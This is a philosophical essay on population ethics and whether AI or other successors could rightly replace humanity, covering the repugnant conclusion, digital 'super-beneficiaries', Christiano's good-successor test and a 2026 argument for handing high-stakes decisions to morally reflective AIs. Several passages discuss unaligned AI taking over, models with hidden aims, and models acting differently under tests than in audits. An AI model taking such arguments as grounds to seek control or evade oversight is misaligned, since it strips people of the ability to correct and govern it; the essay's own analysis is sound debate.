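Suppose eight billion people are alive now. Each will have a lifetime welfare of 50 if humanity continues, and 49 if it doesn't, because it is a little sad to belong to the last generation. In the human future, another 100 billion people live after them, also at 50. In the successor future, 100 billion successors live at 80. In the crowded future, 10,000 billion successors live at 1. In the empty future, no one comes after the people alive now.

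To value a future, we need the number of lives in it, *N* (in billions), and their average welfare, *Q*. For now, we can leave out people who have already died. On the total view, the value is *N* × *Q*. On the average view, it is *Q*. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed a view between these two, because many of us think extra people matter more when the population is small than when it is large. On a variable-value view of this kind, the value is *Q* × *g*(*N*), where *g* rises with *N*, but more and more slowly, and never passes a ceiling. On a critical-level view, the value is *N* × (*Q* − α), where α is the critical level. Greaves gives all four formulas in *Population axiology*. The figures below use a critical level of 10 and *g*(*N*) = 100*N*/(*N* + 100), which is close to *N* for small populations and never reaches 100.

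| Future | Total | Average | Variable value | Critical level of 10 | Existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5,400 | 50 | 2,596 | 4,320 | 400 |
| Successor | 8,392 | 77.7 | 4,035 | 7,312 | 392 |
| Crowded | 10,392 | 1.04 | 103 | −89,688 | 392 |
| Empty | 392 | 49 | 363 | 312 | 392 |

With equal numbers of lives, the successor future ranks higher than the human one on all four formulas, even though existing people lose a little. The successor future could still be better with fewer successors than humans. On the total view, 63 billion successors would be enough, and with a critical level of 10, 58 billion would be.

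The human future scores highest only if we count just existing people, and then only by 8. But this method gives the other three futures the same score, however the successors fare. Greaves illustrates the problem with two futures of equal size, one full of blissful lives and the other full of hellish ones. If all those lives belong to future people, a theory that counts only present people implies that the two futures are equally good. In the table, the score would still be 392 if 100 billion successors lived in torment at −80.

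On the average view, the human future beats the empty one by one point, and only because existing people are happier in it. This result depends heavily on leaving past people out of the average. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that living standards have risen over the centuries, so new generations at today's standard would raise the average across all of history. For example, if 100 billion people have already lived at an average of 10, the average is 30.8 in the human future and 12.9 in the empty one. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many theories like the average view agree with some additive theory once the background population, which we can't affect, is large enough. On the average view, adding a life is then an improvement if it is better than the average life in the background population,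 much as on a critical-level view.

### Small improvements that end badly

On the total view, the crowded future is the best of the four, better even than the future of the successors, who flourish more than the flourishing humans. This is an instance of what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any world of excellent lives there is a better world with far more people, all of whose lives are barely worth living. However low the crowd's welfare level, as long as it is positive, a large enough crowd makes for a better future than the successors do. At level 1 this takes more than 8,000 billion people, and at level 0.1 it takes more than 80,000 billion.

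Parfit reached the same conclusion without assuming the total view, so giving up that view isn't enough to avoid it. His argument has two steps, and we can apply it to the 100 billion successors alone.

| World | First 100 billion | Another 10,000 billion | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | — | 8,000 |
| A+ | 80 | 1 | 18,000 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 20,200 |

World A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and a vast number of others who are glad to be alive, so A+ seems at least as good as A. Z contains the same individuals as A+, but welfare is shared equally, the total is larger, and the average is higher (2 instead of about 1.8). So Z seems better than A+, and therefore better than A. Yet nobody in Z has a life much above zero. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) presents the problem as three plausible claims that can't all be true: A+ is at least as good as A,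 Z is better than A+, and Z is not better than A.

Believers in neutrality answer that A+ is neither better nor worse than A, which is not the same as being at least as good. But Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers a version in which the first step raises all the original people from level 100 to 200 and adds a million times as many others at level 1. He thinks we have to accept that this is an improvement. The second step puts everyone at level 2, which increases both total welfare and equality, as in the original version.

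Parfit thought we could still refuse the second step, because it takes the best lives from 200 down to 2. Art, science and deep friendship would disappear. That reply is much harder to give against his last version. First, the original people go from 100 to 101, while a million times as many others come into existence at 95. Then everyone moves to 99. The best-off lose only two points, and a vast number of people gain four. If that is an improvement, we can apply the same reasoning to the people at 99, and again at 98, until we reach lives that are barely worth living.

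### The impossibility theorems

Parfit hoped that somebody would eventually find a satisfactory theory, which he called Theory X. Several mathematical results suggest that nobody will, unless we give up something that seems obvious. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, describe one that Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989. In plain terms, any ranking of populations must do at least one of these things:

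- imply the repugnant conclusion
- allow that adding lives worth living can make a world worse, even if it affects nobody else
- deny that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare.

If the second and third options are both false, each step from A to Z is acceptable, and we arrive at Z.

One might respond by accepting the repugnant conclusion, or by denying that adding good lives is always harmless. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved a theorem from conditions that are harder to reject. He showed that no ranking can satisfy all five of the following:

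- If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than anyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
- Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
- Raising enough badly off people almost to the level of one better-off person can make up for a slight loss to her.
- Some amount of misery is so bad that adding it is never better than adding lives worth living, however many there are.
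- Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

The total view violates only the last condition. It implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people who suffer horribly. For example, 100 billion successors at 80 have a total welfare of 8,000 billion. The total view implies that it would be better to create 100 billion beings in agony at −80 and another 20,000 billion at 1, because their combined welfare is 12,000 billion. Someone who accepts the crowded future may still reject this one, perhaps because she thinks suffering matters more than happiness.

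The theorems show that no formula can satisfy all the conditions, at least if "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). They don't show which condition is false. Greaves reports that similar results hold if we replace "is better than" with "ought to be chosen rather than", so denying that we have to bring about the best outcome doesn't avoid the problem.

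### Accepting the conclusion

Greaves also notes that accepting the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives would resolve all the theorems, since the total view meets every other condition. Michael Huemer defended this response in 2008. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) lists several of his reasons for distrusting our sense of repugnance. We can't really picture trillions of lives, and we are bad at seeing how much small amounts add up to. We may imagine ourselves in each world and prefer the one where we would live better. We may also take "barely worth living" to describe a bad life, although such a life is by definition slightly good.

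This last mistake is easy to make with Parfit's old description of life in world Z, which offered little except muzak and potatoes. *Population Ethics*, a survey of these theories, reports the argument that such a life wouldn't be worth living. Parfit later suggested that we picture creatures much simpler than ourselves, with slight pleasures like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. This fits the crowded future well, because its successors might be contented beings with very little going on in their minds, rather than deprived versions of us. That makes the future sound less miserable, but it hardly gives us more reason to give up humanity for it.

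The argument about large numbers is also weaker than it looks. Parfit replied that we don't need to be able to imagine every number to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. We can also test the intuition with small numbers that are easy to imagine. Suppose we could create either one child with a lifetime welfare of 80 or 81 children with a welfare of 1 each. On the total view, we should prefer the 81. Many people would still choose the one child.

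Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, agreed that theories of population should not be required to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it has received too much attention. They didn't claim that the conclusion is true. Some of them accept it, while others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for anyone to assess the conclusion. The statement offers little new argument, and the number of people who signed it can't settle a philosophical question. Still, it removes an easy objection to the total view. Someone who denies that the crowded future is better can't just point to the conclusion, and needs to say what is wrong with the reasoning that leads to it.

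Budolfson and Spears (2022), two of the signatories, go further in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, arguing that no plausible theory avoids every form of the conclusion. Suppose ten trillion aliens in a distant galaxy have lives at a welfare level of −50, whatever we do. Adding 100 billion successors at 80 raises average welfare in the universe from −50 to about −48.7, while adding ten trillion beings at 1 raises it to −24.5. The average view therefore implies that we should create the ten trillion beings at 1 rather than the 100 billion at 80.

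The example shows that the average view has such results too. But one could reasonably think that they count against the average view as well, rather than in favour of the total view. On the average view, the crowd is better only because it raises an average that other people's misery has lowered, whereas on the total view it is better even if nobody else exists.

### The price of a critical level

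A critical level removes the problem in its original form. At a level of 10, each life in the crowd counts as −9, so the crowded future is by far the worst of the four. Any level above about 0.2 puts it below the successor future. But a life at 1 is still good for the one who lives it, and counting it as a loss has ugly consequences. Suppose the last humans are followed by 100 billion beings in torment at −80. This future scores −8,688 and the crowded future scores −89,688, so a critical level of 10 implies that it would be better to create 100 billion tormented beings than ten trillion mildly contented ones.

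Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name was unfair, since people who hold such a view would regret that the sufferers exist, but he couldn't see how the view could be true.

A critical level also replaces the repugnant conclusion with a milder version. With the level at 10, the 100 billion successors at 80 contribute 7,000 billion units, so slightly more than 7,000 billion beings at 11 would be better. We could make this easier to accept by raising the critical level until even lives just above it were clearly good. But at a level of 60, adding human lives at 50 would make a future worse. The human future would score −1,080, below the empty future at −88, while the successor future would score 1,912.

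Using a range of critical levels, as Rabinowicz does, avoids some of this. If the range runs from 0 to 10, the crowded future scores higher than the successor future at the bottom of the range and lower at the top, so the two are on a par. The theory no longer implies that the crowded future is better, but it also doesn't imply that the crowded future is worse, which most people who find that future repugnant believe.

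Variable-value views rank the crowded future below the others in the table. With the function used there, no population at level 1 can be worth more than 100, however large it is. But adding ten trillion lives at 1 reduces the value of the empty future from 363 to 103, while adding one billion lives at −80 reduces it only to 286. So these views can imply that creating miserable beings is better than creating happy ones. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prove that, given a mild technical condition, a large class of variable-value views have this implication if they avoid the repugnant conclusion. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), Spears and Stefánsson argue that such views also have repugnant results on plausible assumptions about how many people there will ever be and how well they live.

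Theodore Sider showed that a theory could avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. His formula ranks good lives from best to worst and gives each slightly less weight than the one before. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, a person with a welfare of 100 and another with 20 are together worth about 118. Two people with 61 each are worth only about 116, even though they have more welfare in total and share it equally. On this theory, we should prefer inequality for its own sake. Sider didn't believe the theory, and offered it only to show that such a theory was possible.

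### Goods that no quantity can match

Perhaps some goods are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser ones can make up for their loss. Nebel defends a version of this lexical view on which no population of barely good lives, however large, could contain as much well-being as a population of excellent ones. On this view, the simpler successors' lives would still be good, and each extra one would make the world better, but no number of them could match a world with art, science and love.

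The usual objection is that lives form a continuum. Parfit imagined human beings who stop developing at 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to newborn babies. Surely no extra year of development makes lives so much better that no number of slightly less developed lives could compensate. But if enough people who stopped at 11 would be better than a given number who stopped at 12, and the same holds at every age, then enough babies would be better than any number of adults living the best adult lives. Parfit also applied the argument to a single person. Hardly anyone would exchange a good adult life for a million years with only a baby's pleasures.

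Parfit answered that neighbouring cases are only imprecisely comparable. A large population whose best lives were at level 11 would be neither better nor worse than a smaller one whose best lives were at level 12. Since "not better than" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, many such steps could still end in something definitely worse. Parfit admitted that this sounds implausible when the loss is tiny, as when the best lives fall from 101 to 99 and millions of times as many people gain. He accepted it because he found the repugnant conclusion even harder to believe.

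That is a reasonable way to choose between implausible claims, but it won't persuade people like Huemer, who find the conclusion easier to believe than Parfit did. The view also has trouble with risk. If no number of simple lives can match an excellent population, then a one-in-a-billion chance of the excellent population seems worth more than the certainty of any number of simple lives.

On lexical views, a crowded future of simpler successors would be worse than humanity's survival, however many successors there were, because our lives contain goods that theirs would lack. But other successors might have goods that we lack and can't imagine, so that our pleasures would compare with theirs as a lizard's do with ours. If so, no number of human lives could match a population of these successors. Someone who relies on a lexical view to defend humanity against replacement therefore has to claim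 that no successors could have such higher goods. Parfit's reasons for ranking our goods above those of simpler lives don't rule out that possibility.

### A few minds with enormous welfare

The successors considered so far have been only a little happier than humans. Nozick imagined "utility monsters" who get so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice us all to them. In 1984, Parfit thought it hard to picture a life millions of times more worth living than ours. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious machines could come much closer to such a life than any human could. They use the less insulting term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

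Digital minds could have more well-being than humans, partly because computer hardware could run a mind thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a brain, so it might live through thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. Their pleasures could also be more intense. Evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter has as much at stake. An engineer could design a mind whose pleasures were at least as good as the worst agony is bad. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds could do very well on accounts of well-being that value friendship, knowledge or achievement, since they might pursue more elaborate projects without tiring and keep up deeper friendships for longer.

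Suppose the last humans are followed by just ten minds, each with a lifetime welfare of a trillion. That number is arbitrary, but it makes the ten minds exactly as valuable as the crowd on the total view, with a score of 10,392. This future scores about 1,299 on the average view, 9,622 on the variable-value view, and 10,312 with a critical level of 10. Each of these is far above anything in the table. The average and critical-level views counted against the crowded future because they penalise large numbers of poor lives, but they don't penalise ten superb ones.

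Many people will find this future almost as hard to accept as the crowded one. We could reduce its value as prioritarians do, by giving each unit of welfare less weight the better off its recipient already is. Suppose we count only the square root of each life's welfare. Each giant mind then counts as a million instead of a trillion, and the ten together are worth far less than 100 billion humans, who count as about seven each. But this simple adjustment also strengthens the case for the crowded future. Lives in the crowd still count as 1 each, while those in the successor future fall from 80 to about 9, so the crowd's total goes from a quarter greater than the successors' to eleven times as great.

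*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. Some of the features they list, such as fast copying and a low cost of living, would produce a great many minds rather than any single mind with a superhuman life. The distinction doesn't matter on the total view, but it matters a great deal on the others. If the critical level is 10, for example, adding ten trillion copies with lives at welfare level 1 would make the future far worse, while adding ten minds with superhuman lives would make it much better.

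Shulman and Bostrom consider which size of mind would produce the most welfare from given resources. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a coincidence if minds of roughly human size were best. This suggests that someone who holds the total view shouldn't expect to recommend anything like the successor future, because with a fixed supply of energy and materials, her best future would probably contain either a great many very simple minds or a few vast ones.

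It also weakens one popular reason for not worrying about the repugnant conclusion. Some signatories of the joint statement say that the enormous populations it requires may never be possible. Budolfson and Spears add that disagreements about population rarely matter for policy, because human numbers change slowly and governments have limited options. They may well be right about birth rates and climate change, the issues they had in mind. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can multiply as fast as people can build and pay for the hardware, so a population explosion that would take humans centuries might take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime.

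"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise that would give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do, and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. The paper suggests it might be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, since digital minds could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would make us rich. The compromise is attractive to anyone who hasn't decided which theory is right, and it would let humanity survive alongside its successors. It is less stable once the digital minds exist, because on a simple utilitarian view they could still make better use of the last 0.01%, and we ought to hand it over even if humanity died out as a result.

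## Whether successors would have lives and values worth having

Most theories of population rank better-off successors above the same number of humans, but successors can't be better off than us unless they have some welfare. Machines might write symphonies and settle other planets without feeling anything. Successors who felt a great deal might still be unhappy, devote themselves to something pointless, or be cruel to anyone in their power. To judge a particular kind of successor, we need to know whether they would be conscious, have lives that are good for them, pursue anything worthwhile, and treat others well.

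A favourable answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a favourable answer to the rest.

| Imaginary successors | Conscious? | Good lives? | Worthwhile pursuits? | Kind to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caretakers: machines that feel nothing, extend our mathematics and protect wild animals | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Collectors: blissful minds who harm nobody and fill space with paperclips | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
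| Scholars: brilliant and gentle minds who are always anxious and exhausted | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aristocrats: happy artists whose comforts depend on the labour of suffering servants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad, would prefer the collectors to the caretakers. Someone who cares most about knowledge might prefer the caretakers.

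### Deserving sympathy and deserving the future

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between whether an artificial mind deserves our sympathy and whether it would make a good successor. It deserves sympathy if it can suffer, just as it would be wrong to torture a tyrant because he can feel pain. But the ability to suffer is no reason to put either of them in power. Whether a machine would make a good successor depends mainly on what it wants, because a mind in control of many galaxies would decide what else existed in them.

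Suppose a single happy mind with a lifetime welfare of a million took over a region of space that could have supported a trillion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, and filled the region with paperclips. On the total view, the mind's happiness would count, but it would be one fifty-millionth of the welfare the region could have contained.

Christiano worried that compassionate people would confuse the two issues, and that a campaign for kindness to machines would lead people to let them do whatever they liked. Companies may soon be able to design machines that are very good at winning sympathy. He imagined one with the aims of an automated PepsiCo that was better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted its claim to the future would look like a moral monster. He also recognised that humans are quite capable of being terrible to creatures who do deserve sympathy.

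A being might also be a good trustee without deserving any sympathy, as the caretakers show. If nothing can go well or badly for the caretakers, we can't wrong them, but the animals in their care could still have excellent lives.

### Successors who feel nothing

Hedonists would say that nothing the caretakers did could be good for the caretakers themselves. Other theories of well-being recognize goods that might not depend on experience. Erler lists some in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*: satisfied desires, virtue, knowledge, excellence and valuable relationships. If a desire or a memory is defined by what it does and not by how it feels, an unconscious machine could have both. A human might even survive as such a machine. On a well-known theory of personal identity, a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires links her earlier and later selves, and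 the theory doesn't obviously require the later self to be conscious.

Erler finds this idea coherent but doubts that the goods on his list would be worth much to a being who felt nothing. He asks how many of us would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we could become extraordinary pianists or finish an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and their equivalents in science, ethics and culture keep advancing their fields without any conscious being noticing.

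The sleepwalking example is less decisive than it looks. People who turn down the extra years may be thinking only of what those years would be like for them, and on the theories in question, other things matter too. People also care about things they will never experience. A novelist may want her book to come out after her death, and if desires matter, its publication could be good for her. But she was conscious when she formed the wish, and it is much harder to see why a wish should count if nobody ever felt anything about it.

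Anyone who thinks that satisfying unfelt desires has value must also say which desires count. An engineer could write a short program that "wants" a certain number to stay in its memory, run a trillion copies and satisfy them all. If these desires count, they could make up most of the future's value on a total view. Perhaps only complex desires count, or only those that belong to something like a personality, but it isn't obvious why complexity should create value if experience isn't required.

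Achievement seems a better candidate for value without experience, since a proof is no less elegant if nobody enjoyed finding it. Still, Erler's AlphaZero world has neither conscious composers nor conscious listeners. If it had a few thousand conscious listeners, the machines' music would clearly be worth having. This suggests that unconscious machines could greatly benefit conscious successors but be poor successors on their own.

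Artificial successors might be conscious. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that consciousness is probably not rare. Humans and octopuses both seem to have it, but their last common ancestor was an extremely primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has apparently evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could copy, rather than by anything peculiar to living tissue.

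A critic replied that pleasure and pain may have solved a problem that machines don't have. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, so it must somehow register a bad result. In the usual method of training AI, a separate procedure scores what the system did and adjusts the system, which never receives the score. The critic put the chance that some explanation of this kind is right at about 20%, and admitted that the number was made up. If such an explanation is right, we can infer little about machines from the fact that consciousness evolved several times in animals.

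### Whether their lives would be good for them

Shiller assumes that designers could leave our miseries out of artificial minds, but they might not bother to. If people build machines mainly to do useful work, the machines' welfare may depend on whether contented minds work better than anxious ones.

There is some reason to hope that successors would have good lives. A mind that can foresee the results of its actions may not need anything as crude as pain to keep it out of trouble, and even people working very hard towards a goal mostly try to avoid pain. But fear and stress might remain useful even to very clever minds. The quality of successors' lives would also depend more on their work than on their leisure, because machines that use their resources to produce more will soon outgrow machines that use them for enjoyment. A population could therefore enjoy its leisure and still have bad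 lives overall.

Keeping humans in charge wouldn't remove the risk that machine workers would suffer. Barnett points out that the cheapest way to produce goods would be much the same whether the machines worked for humans or for themselves. If suffering made workers more productive, human owners would also be tempted to allow it.

### Christiano's good successor

Christiano called an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want. He assumed that aligned AI would leave humans time to work out what is worth doing with the universe. He asked which unaligned AIs, with aims of their own, we should be content to see take over.

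Christiano considers an AI a good successor if we should prefer giving it control to taking a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 100, a good successor has to score at least 90. He guessed, very tentatively, that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. If unaligned AIs average 25 and none would be worse than extinction, at most 28% of them could score 90 or more.

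To show that some could, he used a thought experiment he admitted was "completely insane". Suppose we simulate a planet like Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation. Shortly before the simulated beings reach our level of maturity, we show them the real world and give them control of it. They would think much faster than we do, and an ecological disaster couldn't kill them.

If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and get another by emerging from somebody else's simulation. Christiano thought this exchange would be much better for everyone than each civilisation accepting a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and still collect new ones. He therefore proposed testing the simulated beings and handing our world over only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed,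 we would need about ten attempts. We would also have a selfish reason to take part, because we might be the simulated beings taking somebody else's test.

The test is the proposal's weak point. A civilisation passes if it would hand over to a civilisation that would pass, so the definition refers to itself. We would have to predict how aliens would behave at a stage of history we hadn't fully simulated, and they might realise they were being tested and pretend to be generous. Rerunning evolution to find a successor could also create hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering.

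Even if the scheme worked, we might accept dull successors here partly because beings like us would receive a world elsewhere in exchange, and that wouldn't make the dull successors' own future any better. Christiano's simpler argument avoids this problem. He doubted that a civilisation's moral value depends on small details of its origin, such as whether its planet was 10% smaller than ours. If beings came about in much the way we did, we should expect them to be about as good as we are. That is plausible, but it gives little reason to hand over to a machine that a company trained to increase its profits.

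Christiano concluded that some unaligned AIs would probably be good successors and that identifying them might be the most important problem in moral philosophy. He still wanted people to build aligned AI if they could, because it would leave more options open, and he regarded a good unaligned successor as a fallback.

### Whether other values would waste the future

Many people who work on AI safety think that no unaligned AI would be a good successor. On this view, human values have many parts, and most possible minds would lack some or all of them. A mind doesn't become wise or kind just by becoming more intelligent, so even a very intelligent mind that wanted only paperclips would turn a galaxy into paperclips. A future shaped by values chosen more or less at random would therefore probably be worth very little.

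Optimists tend to compare artificial minds to children, who grow up with odd tastes but still make some kind of art. Christiano thought comparing them to corporations was just as realistic. A company's pursuit of profit across the galaxy might be valuable in itself, but we shouldn't assume that it would be.

Barnett rejects the assumption that, on the total view, humans would do much better than unaligned AI. He argues that a person who wants a luxury watch isn't pursuing anything nobler than a machine that wants a paperclip, and that if both enjoy getting what they want, their enjoyment counts equally. Most people don't want to fill the universe with happy beings either. Birth rates are falling, we breed most farm animals to eat them, and we would usually rather protect a wilderness than cover it with computers running happy minds. Machines trained on human writing would also pick up many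 of our moral ideas, so their aims wouldn't be random. Barnett concludes that on the total view, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and could be close to zero, though he still favours it for the sake of people now alive.

One reply to Barnett is that typical human preferences may matter very little. Suppose people spend 99% of their resources on themselves and 1% on creating the happiest minds they can. If the 1% produces a thousand times as much welfare per unit of resources, it contributes about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. Barnett answered that a selfish machine could also make itself intensely happy, and that its happiness would be worth just as much. But a purely selfish being has no reason to create anyone else, while someone who wants happy lives to exist has a reason to create as many as possible.

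Another reply uses a toy model with a million possible sets of values, a thousand of which have human followers with equal influence. If humans stay in control, each of those thousand sets gets a thousandth of the future. If machines take over with a thousand sets of values drawn at random from the million, any given human set has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so its expected share falls to a millionth.

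Barnett objected that similar reasoning should make us afraid of future generations of humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago and might not last another five hundred. The critic who proposed the model accepted that human values could change for the worse, but pointed out that we have much more in common with future humans than with machines. The critic also thought some humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which machines might lack. Barnett thought conscious machines could well come to care about experience, as we do.

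Barnett is right that machines trained on human writing wouldn't have random values, but he admits that a machine can learn everything people have written about kindness without becoming kind. Some machines may come closer to being kind than others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) compared the values that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection with those a median human would reach, and slightly preferred Claude's, but considered the choice close. In the same essay, evhub explains why he remains very worried about later models.

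Barnett also suggests that unaligned machines might be better than humans at producing welfare, since their minds could be more efficient. But humans who stayed in control could create efficient, happy minds too, so the possible happiness of machines is no reason to let them take over. Barnett would need to show that unaligned machines would be more willing than humans to create such minds, and most of his arguments show only that we can't rule this out.

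### Handing decisions to machines that reflect

If ordinary human preferences would waste most of the future's potential value, it might be better to build machines with better values than ours. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually let such machines make most high-stakes decisions. Getting even one moral question wrong could make the future much less valuable. For example, the crowded future would be very good on the total view but very bad on a critical-level view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steered by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise future.

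Humans seem unlikely to steer well. Nearly every past society did things we now find appalling, and we pay almost no attention to the suffering of wild animals. We might not listen if machines told us to change, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it. Machines could be more compassionate than evolution made us, as well as cleverer and faster. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most important decisions only if:

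- there is strong evidence that the machines have no hidden aims, for example because they behave well when they could get away with behaving badly
- they are good at philosophy, sometimes reach moral conclusions that people don't hold, and change their minds in response to reasons
- they don't want to fix their present values for ever
- their preferences are otherwise stable and consistent
- they are intelligent enough for the decisions in question
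- they have already done well with less important decisions, such as running a company.

The proposal doesn't require human extinction. Humans could keep the solar system and govern it as they pleased while machines decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

Nobody can yet be confident of meeting the condition about hidden aims. Anthropic found in 2026 that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training it on documents about its principles and stories of admirable AIs had wider benefits. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes bad behaviour harder to catch.

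The condition about philosophy raises a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog compares humans who overrule wiser machines to a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. We know Carlsen is better because he wins, but ethics has no comparable test, so if a machine reaches a conclusion that every human rejects, we can't easily tell whether it is a discovery or a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers to rate the machine, but that would test how well it argues, and a machine can argue brilliantly from bad premises.

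Other critics object to the handover even if the machines would govern well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls it a terrible idea. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he thinks we should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that almost all future beings may be digital, so keeping humans in power would exclude far more beings than a handover would. If those digital beings exist and are conscious, this is a strong reason to give them a say, a weaker reason to let a few wise machines decide for everyone, and no reason to create billions of digital voters.

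People might also dislike what the machines decided. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will either stay the same or drift. Keeping them fixed would be like letting the ancient Egyptians impose their morality on every later society, but if they drift, the distant future will seem alien to us whoever is in charge. Mogensen's test, however, is whether values changed in ways we could endorse, and two futures that seem equally strange to us now can differ on that. A future that machines imposed for reasons nobody else could follow would fail the test.

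### What evidence could show

How successors would treat others is the easiest of these questions to investigate. People could give artificial minds limited power over animals, weaker machines and eventually humans, and see what they did when they thought nobody was watching. Inspecting their inner workings might reveal whether they meant what they said. Behaving well with limited power wouldn't prove that they would behave well with complete power, just as it doesn't with people, but each success would make it more likely.

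We could use the same methods to learn what successors wanted, but not whether it was worth wanting. If a civilisation devoted itself to mathematics that no human could follow, for example, we might learn everything about its aims and still disagree about whether a world devoted to mathematics was better than one devoted to gardening.

Evidence about successors' welfare would have to come largely from what they chose and avoided, such as whether they went to great lengths to stay alive or asked to be switched off. But designers can shape preferences, and a servant built to love serving would never complain. Whether that servant has a good life depends on whether contentment is enough for a good life, and we can't settle that by observing the servant further.

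We may remain uncertain whether a machine is conscious however much evidence we collect. Scientists can find out which processes in the human brain go with reported experiences and then look for the same processes in the machine. The machine's own reports of experience would be weak evidence if it had learned from human writing how conscious beings talk. Engineers could leave every mention of experience out of its training, and it would be stronger evidence if the machine then raised questions about experience by itself. But someone who believes that only living tissue can feel would expect the machine to do all of this without feeling anything.

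## What other intelligent life might follow if humans died out

Other minds might follow us even if nobody designs them. If humans died out and left no artificial successors, a clever species could still evolve from some surviving animal, or aliens could settle the part of space we never reached. How much extinction would cost therefore depends on what would otherwise fill the future:

loss = V(human future) − *r* × V(replacement)

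Suppose the human future is worth 100, and if we died out there would be a 0.3 chance of another civilisation taking our place, with a future worth 50. The expected loss from extinction would then be 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 85. If the replacement were as good as we would have been, the loss would be 70. If it were a miserable civilisation worth −50, the loss would be 115, because our extinction might lead to a future worse than one with no civilisation at all.

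A replacement may arrive late and have fewer resources, so we should lower *r*. We should also leave out aliens who would live equally well in a distant galaxy whether or not we survived, since their existence doesn't reduce the loss. The formula suits people who care about welfare or achievement, regardless of whose it is. A conservative who values humanity itself would say that most of the loss would remain even with an excellent replacement.

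### A new intelligent species on Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from a coincidence in timing that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun's main lifespan is about 10 billion years. These figures are oddly close, since evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated. If intelligence usually took far less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce any, and the few that do tend to produce it late. We could only find ourselves on one of those few planets, so we should expect to have appeared late.

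Carter concluded that our evolution included one or more "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he contrasted this with the opposite extreme, the view that intelligent life arises wherever it can.

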